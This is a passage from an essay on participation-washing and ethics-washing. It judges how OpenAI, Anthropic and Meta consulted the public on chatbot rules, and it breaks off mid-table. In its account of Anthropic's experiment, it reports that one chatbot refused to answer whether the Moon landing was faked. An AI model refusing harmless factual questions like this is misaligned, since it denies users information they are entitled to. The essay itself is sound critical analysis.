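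Some evidence from large companies suggests that the same gap between policy and practice can have different causes. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded without coordination from the centre, the gap could be intentional or could emerge without anyone planning it. Interviews are an imperfect way to detect bad faith because managers have little reason to confess to it, though talking to outsiders helps. A critic cannot infer cynicism from a gap and an obvious motive for faking, because another company with the same motive may have created the same gap without intending to.

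Bowen gives the example of HSBC, which committed to being carbon neutral in 2005 and announced in 2011 that it would stop. HSBC said the market for carbon offsets had not developed as it expected, but a sceptic might suspect that the pledge had become expensive. The public record would be the same in either case.

She therefore treats greenwashing as one part of "symbolic corporate environmentalism", the shared meanings that surround any change managers say they are making for the environment. Effective measures have such meanings too. HSBC's headquarters outside Chicago had a gold rating under LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings, and its architect praised its environmental design. The environmental group NRDC objected that people could reach the building only by car, and that their journeys caused far more emissions than the design saved. The dispute was about whether the building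 helped the environment overall. Nobody doubted that the building was a symbol of HSBC's concern, and it would have been one even if NRDC was wrong.

An ethics board is always partly a symbol, so calling it "symbolic" is not in itself a criticism. Bowen uses "merely symbolic" for measures that have a symbolic effect but no link to better results, and "greenwashing" for cases where a company creates that gap deliberately. In the book's last chapter, *Implications and conclusions*, she adds that some symbolic activity gives investors, customers and regulators useful information about a company.

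Bowen also doubts that companies always create the gap alone. Environmental groups that work with a company may suspend their disbelief to keep the conversation going, and can end up joining it in "collective self-deception". Outside members of an ethics board face a similar temptation, because they lose whatever chance they had of improving the board if they publicly call it useless.

### Policies that fail after a company carries them out

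Meyer and Rowan described organisations that don't do what their policies require. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between policy and practice. They argue that another kind of decoupling, a gap between means and ends, has become more common and matters more. In this kind, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy does little for the goal it is supposed to serve.

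Suppose a company requires every team to complete a fairness review before launching a product. There is a gap between policy and practice if teams skip the review, and a gap between means and ends if every team completes it but the products treat people as unfairly as before.

Bromley and Powell think the second gap has spread because organisations face growing pressure to be accountable and to do what their policies say. It is hard to see whether such policies work, and trying to monitor them complicates the organisation's structure, keeps it constantly reforming itself, and often diverts resources from its core goals. At an AI company this might mean another committee, a new version of the review form every year, and engineers who spend their time on paperwork instead of on the faults it describes, all of which looks like progress, even to the people doing it.

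The two gaps require different evidence. If a company claims to review every product but its teams skip reviews, the claim is false, and the company's own records would show this. If the reviews take place but achieve nothing, the claim is still true, so a critic has to show that the company implied more, for instance that its reviews make its products fair. The critic then needs some measure of fairness to prove that implication wrong.

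Cynicism is also less likely in the second case, though still possible. A company that only wanted to look ethical could do so for less money than it costs to review every product.

Counting the second kind of gap as washing could make the term too broad. Many honest policies fail, and a company that tries a review, finds that it doesn't work and says so hasn't misled anyone. The charge of overstatement is fair if the company keeps presenting the review as a success without checking whether it worked, or after finding that it didn't.

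### The three charges compared

Participation can be hollow without a liar too, and it adds the possibility of extraction. The table sets out what each charge involves.

| | Cynicism | Overstatement | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What critics allege | The organisation knew the exercise was empty and ran it to mislead people or avoid regulation | The organisation presented the exercise as more influential or democratic than it was | The organisation took people's labour, data or knowledge without consent, credit or pay |
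| What would prove it | Messages, minutes or testimony showing what managers knew and wanted | A public claim that goes beyond the record of what the exercise changed | The terms people agreed to, what they received, and how the organisation used their work |
| What would refute it | Records showing that the decision was open and that managers took the results seriously | A record showing as much influence as an ordinary reader would infer from the claim | Evidence that people understood the use, could refuse, and received the credit or pay they were due |
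| What remedy follows | Outside investigation and rules that don't depend on goodwill | A corrected description, or the influence that the organisation advertised | Consent, credit and payment, or an end to the use |

Cynicism is the hardest charge to prove. In IEDP's *Beyond greenwashing*, Michael Lenox, a professor of business strategy, says that intent is central to greenwashing but very hard to prove without boardroom minutes. Volkswagen's claims about its diesel cars were false, but BP's attempts to become safer and greener after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill were hard to judge because outsiders could not tell whether its culture had changed or the change was superficial. If intent were central, most accusations of greenwashing would have to remain suspicions, which gives critics a practical reason to begin with a charge of overstatement.

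It can also be unclear whose knowledge counts. The engineers may know that nobody reads the public's suggestions while the chief executive believes that staff study them all. Strictly, the charge of cynicism holds only if someone with power over the exercise knew it was empty. But if a critic shows that a claim is misleading and the company repeats it unchanged, that is some evidence of bad faith, even if the claim was at first an honest mistake.

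The cynicism charge is also hard to refute, because a determined critic can interpret every concession as part of the performance. Someone making the charge should therefore be able to name a result that would change their mind, such as the company delaying a profitable product because participants objected. A company that wanted only a show would have little reason to make such an expensive concession, though one concession would not prove that the whole exercise was sincere.

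The extraction charge depends on what people agreed to. A company has not exploited someone who knowingly volunteers an evening to comment on its rules just because it didn't pay them. Consent is weaker when people are too poor to refuse a small reward, as Sloane and colleagues pointed out, or when the company misdescribes what it wants.

One exercise can be guilty of any of the three without the others. Three invented companies show how:

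- The first sets up an advisory panel, pays its members well and says accurately that they have no power. Its managers have privately agreed to ignore the panel, which exists so that they can mention it to legislators. This is cynicism without overstatement or extraction.
- The second pays 500 people to discuss its rules and takes their views seriously, but makes only minor changes. An enthusiastic press officer then announces that the public wrote the rules. This is overstatement alone.
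- The third lets participants rewrite an important rule and describes their influence correctly. It also uses their written answers to train a commercial product, which it never mentioned to them. This is extraction, although the participants had real power over the rule.

The first company is probably the rarest. An empty panel impresses legislators more if they overestimate it, so a cynical company will usually be tempted to exaggerate too. Critics who find an overstatement may therefore feel that they have found cynicism, but an overstatement doesn't prove it, because the second company exaggerated just as much without being cynical.

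A critic can find fault without making any of the three charges. Arnstein could place a committee on her ladder without knowing what officials intended, and the legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticises AI constitutions without alleging bad faith.

### An invented consultation

In another invented example, a company has a document that sets out how its chatbot should behave, and it asks the public for proposals. It receives 75. Staff find that 40 of them are already in the document, and they adopt five of the remaining 35. The company then announces that its document now includes 60% of the public's proposals.

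The figure is correct, since 40 plus 5 is 45, and 45 is 60% of 75. But there are other ways to describe the same result:

- Before the consultation, the document already contained 40 of the 75 proposals, or 53%.
- The company adopted 5 of the 35 new proposals, or 14%.
- The consultation therefore added 5 of the 75 proposals to the document, or about 7%.

The company could have rejected every new idea and still announced that its document included more than half of the public's proposals. The 60% figure mostly measures how far the public already agreed with the company, though many readers would take it as a measure of how much the public changed the document.

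Like the hotel towel card, this is a true statement that misleads by what it leaves out. How serious the overstatement is depends on the wording. "Our document includes 60% of the public's proposals" is true but easy to misread. "The public shaped 60% of our document" would be false, because 60% is a share of the proposals and doesn't measure how much of the document came from them. The company could have avoided the problem by writing, "Of 75 proposals, 40 were already in our document. We adopted five of the other 35."

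The company has some reasonable replies. The 40 proposals that matched suggest that those rules have public support, which might discourage managers from deleting them later. One of the five changes could matter more than dozens of improvements in wording if it stops the chatbot from passing private conversations to advertisers. The company may also have had good reasons to reject the other 30 proposals, since some might be illegal or contradict one another.

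These replies show that the consultation was worth holding, but they don't justify the announcement, which didn't explain how important the five changes were and let readers credit the public with the other 40. The counts also depend on staff, who could change the percentage by splitting one broad proposal into three or by treating a vague resemblance as a match.

Nothing so far supports a charge of cynicism. Somebody in the press office may have divided 45 by 75 because it was the obvious calculation. There is also no sign of extraction, if the participants were volunteers who knew what the company would do with their answers.

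Now suppose a journalist obtains an internal memo written three weeks before the consultation opened. In it, the head of policy tells colleagues that the text is final and already contains several unpublished additions, which the company will credit to the public if anybody suggests them. The head of policy adds that the consultation has to finish before a parliamentary committee votes on an AI bill. The five "adopted" proposals were all among those additions.

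The 60% figure is still correct. All 45 proposals were in the company's text before anyone answered, so the public's influence falls from five items to none. The overstatement is worse, because the claim to have adopted five proposals is now false. The cynicism charge had lacked evidence that a person in charge knew the exercise was empty and wanted it for another purpose, and the memo provides it.

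The memo may also affect the extraction charge. The participants gave their time because they thought they could influence the document, and the company used it to impress a parliamentary committee. They consented to something different from what happened. Paying them would have made up for some of the lost time, but not for the deception.

Correcting the press release was a sensible remedy before the memo came out. Afterwards, few people would trust a correction from the same managers. The committee would have good reason to disregard the consultation, and an outside body should probably examine any future consultation.

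A different memo would support a weaker conclusion. If the head of policy had written that the company could make only about five changes that year, the consultation would have been limited but real, and the company's fault would be hiding the limit. If a junior employee had written that the whole thing was pointless, the memo would show one person's opinion. And if earlier drafts proved that managers reopened the text after reading the replies, even the original memo would be weaker evidence, because it would record a plan they had abandoned.

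### Can an empty promise become binding?

Some scholars of corporate social responsibility (CSR) defend companies whose actions fall short of their words. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argue that this gap is "not necessarily a bad thing" and may stimulate improvement. They consider talk a kind of action, so announcing an ideal may help to bring about change even when the company doesn't fully live up to it.

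An announcement can work in this way because employees can quote it in a meeting and journalists can ask what became of it. Managers who used to ignore the ideal now have to explain themselves. Emerald Publishing summarises a study in which Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States. They thought that public statements prompted action inside their companies and made the companies accountable to outsiders, and one executive called such statements a "commitment device". But their job is to produce or carry out these statements, so they have reason to believe in them, and their impressions are weaker evidence than a record of decisions would be.

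According to O'Brien and Lerman, for example, employees who wanted Kay Coles James removed from Google's advisory council said that her views did not fit the values Google professed. The company had given its critics a standard to hold it to. They used it successfully, but against a member of an advisory panel, which is much easier to give up than a profitable product.

Bowen similarly argues that a symbolic environmental label or policy that critics dismiss as greenwash may spread an idea, change employees' attitudes and lead to deeper commitments later. In the short run, the gap between words and actions can still harm society.

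Other scholars think aspirational talk can go badly. Winkler and colleagues (2020), in *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk*, say that researchers are divided over whether talk that contradicts a company's present practice helps. In their account, managers who persuade themselves with their own rhetoric may at first attract attention and scrutiny from staff, but if they keep repeating it, tensions grow and people disengage. To avoid this, they think, managers have to move to "agonistic" rhetoric, which leaves room for open disagreement. This is also a conceptual argument, so it does not show how often promises bind companies or how often they make people indifferent.

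The defence needs a condition under which it would fail, because otherwise a company can answer every broken promise by saying that it hasn't got there yet. If Christensen and colleagues are right about a particular promise, the gap between words and practice should narrow over time, and people should sometimes have used the promise to change a decision. If the gap stays the same for years, or managers ignore everyone who quotes the promise, it has not bound them. The defence is also weaker if a company drops a promise as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.

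Google's AI Principles are a difficult case. Their list of forbidden applications, which Google removed in 2025, may have restrained the company for more than six years, or Google may have had little interest in those applications until shortly before it removed the list. Records of projects that Google rejected because of the list would help show which is true.

Testing the defence across many companies is harder still. A company that already plans to improve is more likely to announce it, so companies that make ambitious promises might do better than similar ones that stay silent, even if the promises have no effect. Researchers would learn more by comparing companies with similar plans and budgets, only some of which announced their plans.

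Even where the defence succeeds, it doesn't answer all three charges. It applies to statements about the future, but the invented company's 60% was about the past. A claim that the public has already had an influence is either accurate or misleading. An inspiring promise also doesn't compensate people whose work a company has used without telling them.

The defence also doesn't require sincerity, so a promise can work even when critics are right that the motive was cynical. A company might promise public control of its chatbot's rules purely to please legislators, and then find that its own staff and customers insist that it keep the promise.

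## Do the charges fit the companies' consultations on AI values?

In May 2023 OpenAI came fairly close to promising the public a say in its chatbot's rules. It wrote that no single person, company or country should dictate how AI systems behave, and offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test a "democratic process" for deciding those rules. The same year, Anthropic asked a sample of Americans to propose rules for a chatbot, and Meta gathered people in four countries to discuss generative AI. In 2025 OpenAI held a consultation on its own published rules. Critics have called such efforts market research, tokenism and "democracy washing".

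### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release its code. Teams could choose from a list of questions, such as whether a chatbot should ever give medical advice, or how far it should adapt to a user's tastes. OpenAI said the results were not meant to bind it, "at least for now", and that the programme should complement government regulation, not replace it.

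OpenAI also listed participation-washing among the things that can undermine a democratic process, and linked to the paper by Sloane and colleagues. A cynical company could do the same, so this is weak evidence of its motives. But OpenAI said the results were not binding, so it is hard to argue that it misled anyone about how much influence they would have.

The word "democratic" is easier to attack. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides on an outcome. The teams' participants could agree on an outcome, but OpenAI was free to ignore it. Marci Harris of the civic-technology organisation POPVOX told a conference that a process that binds nobody is by definition not democratic, and compared these exercises to market research. By OpenAI's own definition, she has a good case. OpenAI also used the phrase "democratic-in-spirit"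 in the same announcement, which was a fairer description.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) reported that nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries had applied. Some of the findings should worry any company that wants to consult the public cheaply. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people, and most had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. But one team's American participants produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each had over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

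OpenAI then announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into the company's models. This commitment was firmer than the one in 2023, and outsiders could later check whether the company had kept it.

### What the grant teams thought

Moats and Ganguly, in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, studied the call for proposals and the teams' reports, and questioned people from about half the teams. They identified six assumptions behind the programme:

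- Participation has to work on a large scale.
- It concerns a single general-purpose model.
- One procedure will suit everybody.
- The aim is to extract abstract principles.
- People need to agree on those principles.
- The participants should be statistically representative.

These assumptions limit what participants can say. Someone who objects to OpenAI's business model, or who doesn't want a chatbot in their child's school at all, can't express that as a principle for how the chatbot should behave. Moats and Ganguly tried a more open discussion with a few teachers in Kolkata, who had ChatGPT write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples, but the teachers didn't see them as a barrier. One teacher worried that if teachers across the country used the same tool, students would learn to predict the questions. A small group recruited through personal contacts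 proves little about teachers in general, but the discussion shows how a vote on principles could miss a practical problem.

One grant went to Ubuntu-AI, a project that addressed the extraction charge directly. It designed an image generator for African artists that would trace each picture back to the work it drew on, so that the artists could receive credit and pay. Moats and Ganguly thought it was the only project that tried to give the affected community some ownership. But its solution was for a separate, specialised system and did nothing for the people whose work had gone into ChatGPT.

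The best evidence for a cynical reading comes from the teams, many of which had the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in the results. Some suspected that it already had a plan. Yet they told Moats and Ganguly that the company had not tried to steer their work, and it later invited some of them to collaborate. OpenAI may also have lost interest for other reasons, as its board dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, while the programme was running.

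Moats and Ganguly raised the possibility that the exercises were a "smokescreen" against outside regulation, but said they did not doubt the good intentions of the teams or of the OpenAI staff who ran the programme. Both could be true if senior managers had different aims from their staff, but the teams' impressions are not enough to show that they did.

OpenAI also took part in a smaller exercise with a more modest claim. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked people which risks AI developers should measure first. Participants chose between pairs of statements and could add their own. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes OpenAI as the "committed audience", a role that clearly commits the company only to listening.

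### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people. In August the company published the fuller exercise, in which about 1,000 people ranked possible answers and OpenAI compared their rankings with the Model Spec.

The participants never read the Model Spec. Each ranked answers to between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and gave reasons for the rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec and rank the same answers according to its interpretation of the Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agreed with the Spec.

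The figure doesn't fully support that conclusion. The 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model had already learned from data about human preferences. It might have ranked many of the answers as people do even without the Spec. OpenAI could have tested this by giving the model a very different set of rules and seeing how far agreement fell. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree with people about half the time. The summary at the top of LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the result only as "80% agreement".

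The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposals, some to clarify wording where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, and others to change a principle. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority. The changes it accepted were for the next version of the Spec, and it identified two areas in which it had not followed the participants.

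OpenAI was cautious mainly because the participants had not considered wider risks. For example, a permissive rule on political content might seem harmless in one conversation but allow someone to manipulate voters on a large scale. This is a sensible worry, but OpenAI had designed the exercise so that people judged one prompt at a time and did not weigh such risks. It then gave their answers less weight partly for that reason. Participants who had heard the arguments about mass manipulation might have agreed with the company, or they might have proposed a better rule.

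OpenAI also did not ask the participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant. It listed this among the study's limitations, along with the small sample, the requirement to read English, and the possibility that people would not accept such an automated process as legitimate.

The charge of cynicism doesn't fit OpenAI's consultation well. The company published the participants' answers as a dataset, explained its methods and adopted some changes. Arnstein would put it on the consultation rung of her ladder, since the company kept the power to make every decision. Pateman would probably call it partial participation, because the public had some influence.

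The overstatement charge fits better, although most of the August announcement was candid. The claim about agreement with the Spec is one example. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. A survey of 1,000 people may help a company notice bad rules, but it doesn't give humanity control over them.

### Anthropic's public constitution

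Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to write a chatbot's rules themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex, income and region, used a website called Polis to propose principles and vote on each other's. The organisers excluded people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data.

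The participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements. Some of the "irrelevant" statements were real demands, for example that the AI should report illegal activity. The researchers left this one out because no change to a constitution could give the model that ability. Like OpenAI's grant teams, the participants could influence how a chatbot answered, but not what the company built.

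To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, they estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. They chose that cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

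*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a kind of rule by the majority, which is only partly right. One group was nearly twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and only 40% of the smaller group supported a statement, about three-quarters of all participants would support it, but it would score 0.38 and fail. The method protects a minority large and distinct enough to form its own voting group, but does much less for a small minority scattered across both groups.

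The researchers then trained two versions of a model, one on the public's constitution and the other on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |
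| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The two ratings are Elo scores, so a higher number means people preferred the model's answers more often. The difference in helpfulness was too small to be meaningful, and the difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant. The bias test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information. The public's version improved most on disability, perhaps because its constitution included a principle favoring answers that were accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities.

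Huang and colleagues found that the two constitutions shared roughly 50% of their concepts. The public's constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and tended to describe what a chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid. These differences affected some answers. Asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the chatbot trained on the public's constitution explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other chatbot refused to answer.

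The 50% figure has some of the same problems as the invented company's 60%. It measures how far the public agreed with Anthropic, and it depends on how the researchers labelled the ideas. Seven of the 21 statements the organisers posted to get people started also came directly from Anthropic's constitution, though Huang and colleagues thought these were unlikely to have made much difference among 275 statements. They described the 50% as overlap, not public influence, so the figure itself isn't an overstatement.

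The organisers' instructions to participants are more open to question. The organisers told them that the process would produce rules to train an AI chatbot, and that the researchers running it wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values. Both statements were true, since the researchers did train a chatbot on the rules. A participant could reasonably have expected the rules to govern a product that people use, but the model was for research. A sentence in the instructions saying so would have prevented the misunderstanding.

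The extraction charge is weak here. People knew they were writing rules for a chatbot, and the researchers removed identifying details before publishing the answers for anyone to use.

### Did Anthropic ignore the results?

Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Anthropic's "product arm ignored the evidence" from the company's own experiment. He says the experiment showed that public participation was feasible and produced a different and in some respects better model. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long new constitution for Claude that he says did not mention the experiment or use any of its lessons.

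This is too strong as a description of the whole period. In the model card for Claude 3, a technical report published in March 2024, Anthropic said it had taken a principle encouraging respect for disability rights from Collective Constitutional AI and added it to Claude's constitution. At least one of the public's ideas therefore reached a commercial product within months.

But one principle is not much. If about half of the public's 95 ideas were new to Anthropic, it adopted about one in 48 of the new ones, as far as that model card shows. That is a smaller share than the invented company's five out of 35, though Anthropic did not boast about it.

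Abiri's narrower claim, about the 2026 constitution, is harder to answer. There, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions, which resembles the public's demand for objectivity, but the company could easily have arrived at this on its own. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) compared the new document with the 2023 version and found that Anthropic now supports its rules with its own ethical arguments instead of relying on outside sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This makes it difficult to trace any provision to the public exercise. Beltoft and colleagues find the change troubling because it weakens the link between Claude's values and the people who use it.

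Abiri also restates the "roughly 50% overlap" as 50% divergence. That is fair arithmetic, but neither figure measures how much the differences mattered. A company's constitution could differ from the public's on dozens of points of tone while agreeing with it about everything dangerous.

None of this amounts to participation-washing, because Anthropic did not present the 2026 constitution as the public's work. According to the Harvard Gazette, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of more than a dozen outside reviewers, told an audience that the company had been open about the document not being a constitution in the legal sense, "flowing from the governed". A company that consults the public once and then stops may deserve criticism, but it is participation-washing only if it keeps claiming credit for the consultation.

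Abiri does not allege washing either. He says he doesn't think Anthropic is acting in bad faith, and he praises the constitution as serious and transparent. But he argues that transparency is not the same as legitimacy. Anthropic may explain its choices well, but the people affected by Claude never authorised it to make them. Even if the company had adopted all 95 of the public's ideas, the decision would still have been its own, and a sample of Americans could not have authorised it on behalf of users in other countries.

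Abiri's other complaint comes closer to a charge of ethics-washing. Anthropic confirmed to Time magazine that models it supplies to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. In one passage of the constitution, Claude may refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier may refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A reader who admires that passage might assume that it covers military use. However, Anthropic says in the constitution that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so it did not hide the exception.

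Anthropic also accepted a penalty for keeping its limits on military use. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously kept for foreign adversaries. A company that only wanted to look ethical would probably have given in. Abiri credits Anthropic for refusing, but points out that the limits were in a contract and that the constitution played no part. He thinks legislatures should settle such questions, so that the answers don't depend on one chief executive's courage.

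### Meta's Community Forums

Meta calls its consultations Community Forums. In October 2023 it held one on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, involving about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered survey questions before and after discussing the issues in small groups. They had more opportunity to hear each other's arguments than the people who voted on Anthropic's website or ranked answers for OpenAI.

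The surveys can show how discussion changed people's opinions, but not whether those opinions changed Meta's products, because a company could run an excellent forum and ignore the results.

Outsiders have had little evidence for judging such cases. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, looked for published examples of public participation at commercial AI companies and found very few. One was an earlier Meta project, in which the consultancy BIT helped the company set up citizens' assemblies on climate misinformation.

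### What people inside the companies said

Groves and colleagues also interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine who worked in commercial AI labs and three outside experts. The researchers worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that takes no money from technology companies. Their interviews came before the OpenAI and Anthropic exercises and help explain why those exercises took the form they did.

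Two interviewees used the term "participation washing" when discussing what made participation difficult. Most interviewees said they felt a strong responsibility to avoid tokenism. But participation took time and money, few of their colleagues had the skills for it, and nobody clearly had the job of organising it. Groves and colleagues concluded that the participation that did happen gave people no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies.

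One employee of a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. There might have been an innocent reason, such as a badly worded question, but if managers said this because they disliked the answer, it is the closest thing to evidence of cynicism in any of these studies. The same employee parodied a colleague's reasoning: the company had talked to some Black people, they had said it was fine, and so the company was being fair. Groves and colleagues kept the interviewees anonymous, so nobody can connect either remark to a particular consultation.

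The interviewees were probably more sympathetic to participation than most of their colleagues, since the researchers chose many of them for their interest in the subject. That gives their doubts more weight, but it also means the study can't show how common these problems are across the industry.

Other findings closely match what happened later. Two interviewees said companies often bring in subject experts in place of ordinary people, as Anthropic did when it chose reviewers for its 2026 constitution. Several thought participation was harder for general-purpose systems, because people cannot easily say how a product should behave when it might do almost anything. OpenAI dealt with this in its ranking exercise by showing people specific conversations, but it then had to guess which general rules their choices implied.

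Interviewees also told Groves and colleagues that companies had little reason to publish what they learned, because doing so might help competitors or attract bad publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic published enough detail for outsiders to find faults in their exercises. Critics can't examine consultations that companies keep private, and if they attack only the companies that publish, they may give the others another reason to keep quiet.

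### When does a pilot become democracy-washing?

Aviv Ovadya, who researches democratic ways to govern AI, has warned that such exercises could become permanent "democracy washing". He does not oppose consulting the public. OpenAI thanked him in both its announcements about the grants, and he helped develop a method that one of the grant teams tested.

A first experiment can reasonably be small and non-binding, because nobody knows yet whether the method works, but this excuse gets weaker each time a company uses it. In 2023 OpenAI said its grants were a first step towards something more ambitious and left open the possibility of binding results. In 2025 it described its work on the Model Spec as an early-stage experiment, and again kept the final decision. The second exercise did change some rules, which the first had not set out to do. That was progress, but the public had no more right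 to decide than before.

Organisers of these consultations have replied that they went to the companies because the companies make the decisions. This is a good reason to work with OpenAI or Anthropic, since a citizens' assembly with no connection to either might have a better claim to independence but less effect on any chatbot. However, a group can work closely with decision-makers without having power over them, as Selznick's farmers' associations did with the Tennessee Valley Authority.

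The organisers also depend on the companies' cooperation. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* names OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners, and two of the project's staff wrote the study of Anthropic's experiment with five people who had worked at Anthropic. Much like the outside members of an ethics board, the organisers have something to lose if they publicly call a partner's consultation empty. This doesn't make their results wrong, and they published the data so that others could check them.

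### Proposals from 2026

Beltoft and colleagues have recently tried to design a process that a company would find harder to ignore. Citizens would continually suggest and challenge provisions in an AI constitution, and a joint committee of citizens and developers would decide on them. If disagreement persisted, the constitution would record the minority's version beside the majority's, so that an outsider could see whether the same group kept losing.

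They tested the idea in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a 50-member committee, half of whose members were developers. The process reliably kept out harmful rules until more than 55% of the citizens were trying to get them in. When developers held 75% of the seats, it kept those rules out even if every citizen was malicious.

However, the simulation assumes that all the developers act in good faith. Participation-washing is the opposite danger, in which the public is sincere and the company isn't. Giving developers more seats would make it worse. Beltoft and colleagues admit that it is "hard to prevent by design" and say they can only urge developers to take people's contributions seriously.

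*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a financial incentive instead. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans, serving for two years after three months of training, would choose three AI constitutions from a pool of submissions. Companies could refuse to train their models on these constitutions, but they would then be ineligible for federal contracts that require one.

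Under this plan, no company could cancel the effects of the public's choice after seeing the results. But the council would only select constitutions, not write them, and many of the candidates would come from the AI companies. Members of the public could submit one only if they collected 100,000 signatures. If the companies' drafts were all similar on a question that mattered to the council, its members would have very little to choose between on that question, even though their vote counted.

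## How can an outsider tell washing from a serious effort?

Researchers have proposed several tests, most of which don't consider motive. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, wrote theirs for people who are neither AI experts nor company insiders. They leave intentions out of their definition of ethics-washing because outsiders can't observe them. Their test is whether a company's ethics office has any power.

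### When does an ethics office have power?

Biddle and colleagues understand power as the ability to influence others to do something they would not otherwise do. To find out which departments have it, they use a theory that David Hickson and others published in 1971, which holds that a department gains power when the rest of the organisation depends on it. The department has to meet three conditions, at least to some degree:

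- It copes with uncertainty. An ethics office does so if it influences decisions about AI systems whose effects nobody can predict with confidence.
- It is hard to replace. An ethics office needs people who know ethics, understand the technology and can work with engineers who want to be first to publish or sell.
- It is central. Its work affects that of other departments, and the organisation's main business would quickly suffer without it.

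In their view, an ethics office is merely symbolic unless it has this kind of power. They expect few offices to keep it for long, because a company will depend on its ethics office only while customers, governments or people it can't do without are pressing it to behave well.

The only real case Biddle and colleagues examine is Google's 2019 advisory council. They conclude that closing the council would not have disrupted the company even if the council had operated for longer. That seems right, but it is a judgement about the council's design. They also accept that a company with a powerless ethics office is not necessarily ethics-washing. It is ethics-washing only if it advertises the office as more than it is, which Google had hardly done.

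An ineffective ethics office could also pass the test. Suppose a law forbids a company from selling any AI product without a certificate from its ethics office. The office would then be central, hard to replace, and able to protect the company from legal uncertainty, but it could sign every certificate without reading the file. Biddle and colleagues assume that a powerful office will constrain other departments, but it will do so only if it uses its power.

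The questions Biddle and colleagues suggest for investigators deal with this problem better than the theory does. One is whether the ethics office can refuse to approve a project and, if so, whether it ever has. Wagner's six criteria did not cover this directly. Other questions are whether the office issues specific requirements about data or design, whether other departments follow them, who can dismiss its members, and how its staff and budget compare with those of the research teams. Comparing staff and budgets can reveal an office that has real power but is too small for the company it is supposed to watch. Biddle and colleagues also describe offices that waive reviews when a deadline is near, which resembles Frimpong's "ethics suppression", and offices that use their power to cover up misconduct.

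An outsider can begin by questioning the company. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its commitment to ethics has a duty to answer critical questions about it in good faith. If the company refuses or sends a form letter, that is a reason to suspect ethics-washing, though not a conclusive one.

A company's silence seems to me weak evidence of washing, because a cautious lawyer may have told an honest company to say nothing. A good reply is also weak evidence of a serious effort, since a dishonest company may employ people who write well. Replies are most useful when they contain something others can check, such as the number of projects the ethics office stopped last year.

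### How much power does a consultation give people?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for consultations called the Democracy Levels. The scale measures how far decision-making power has moved from a company or government to a democratic process, and is inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people.

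| Level | Who has the power | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone | The company writes them |
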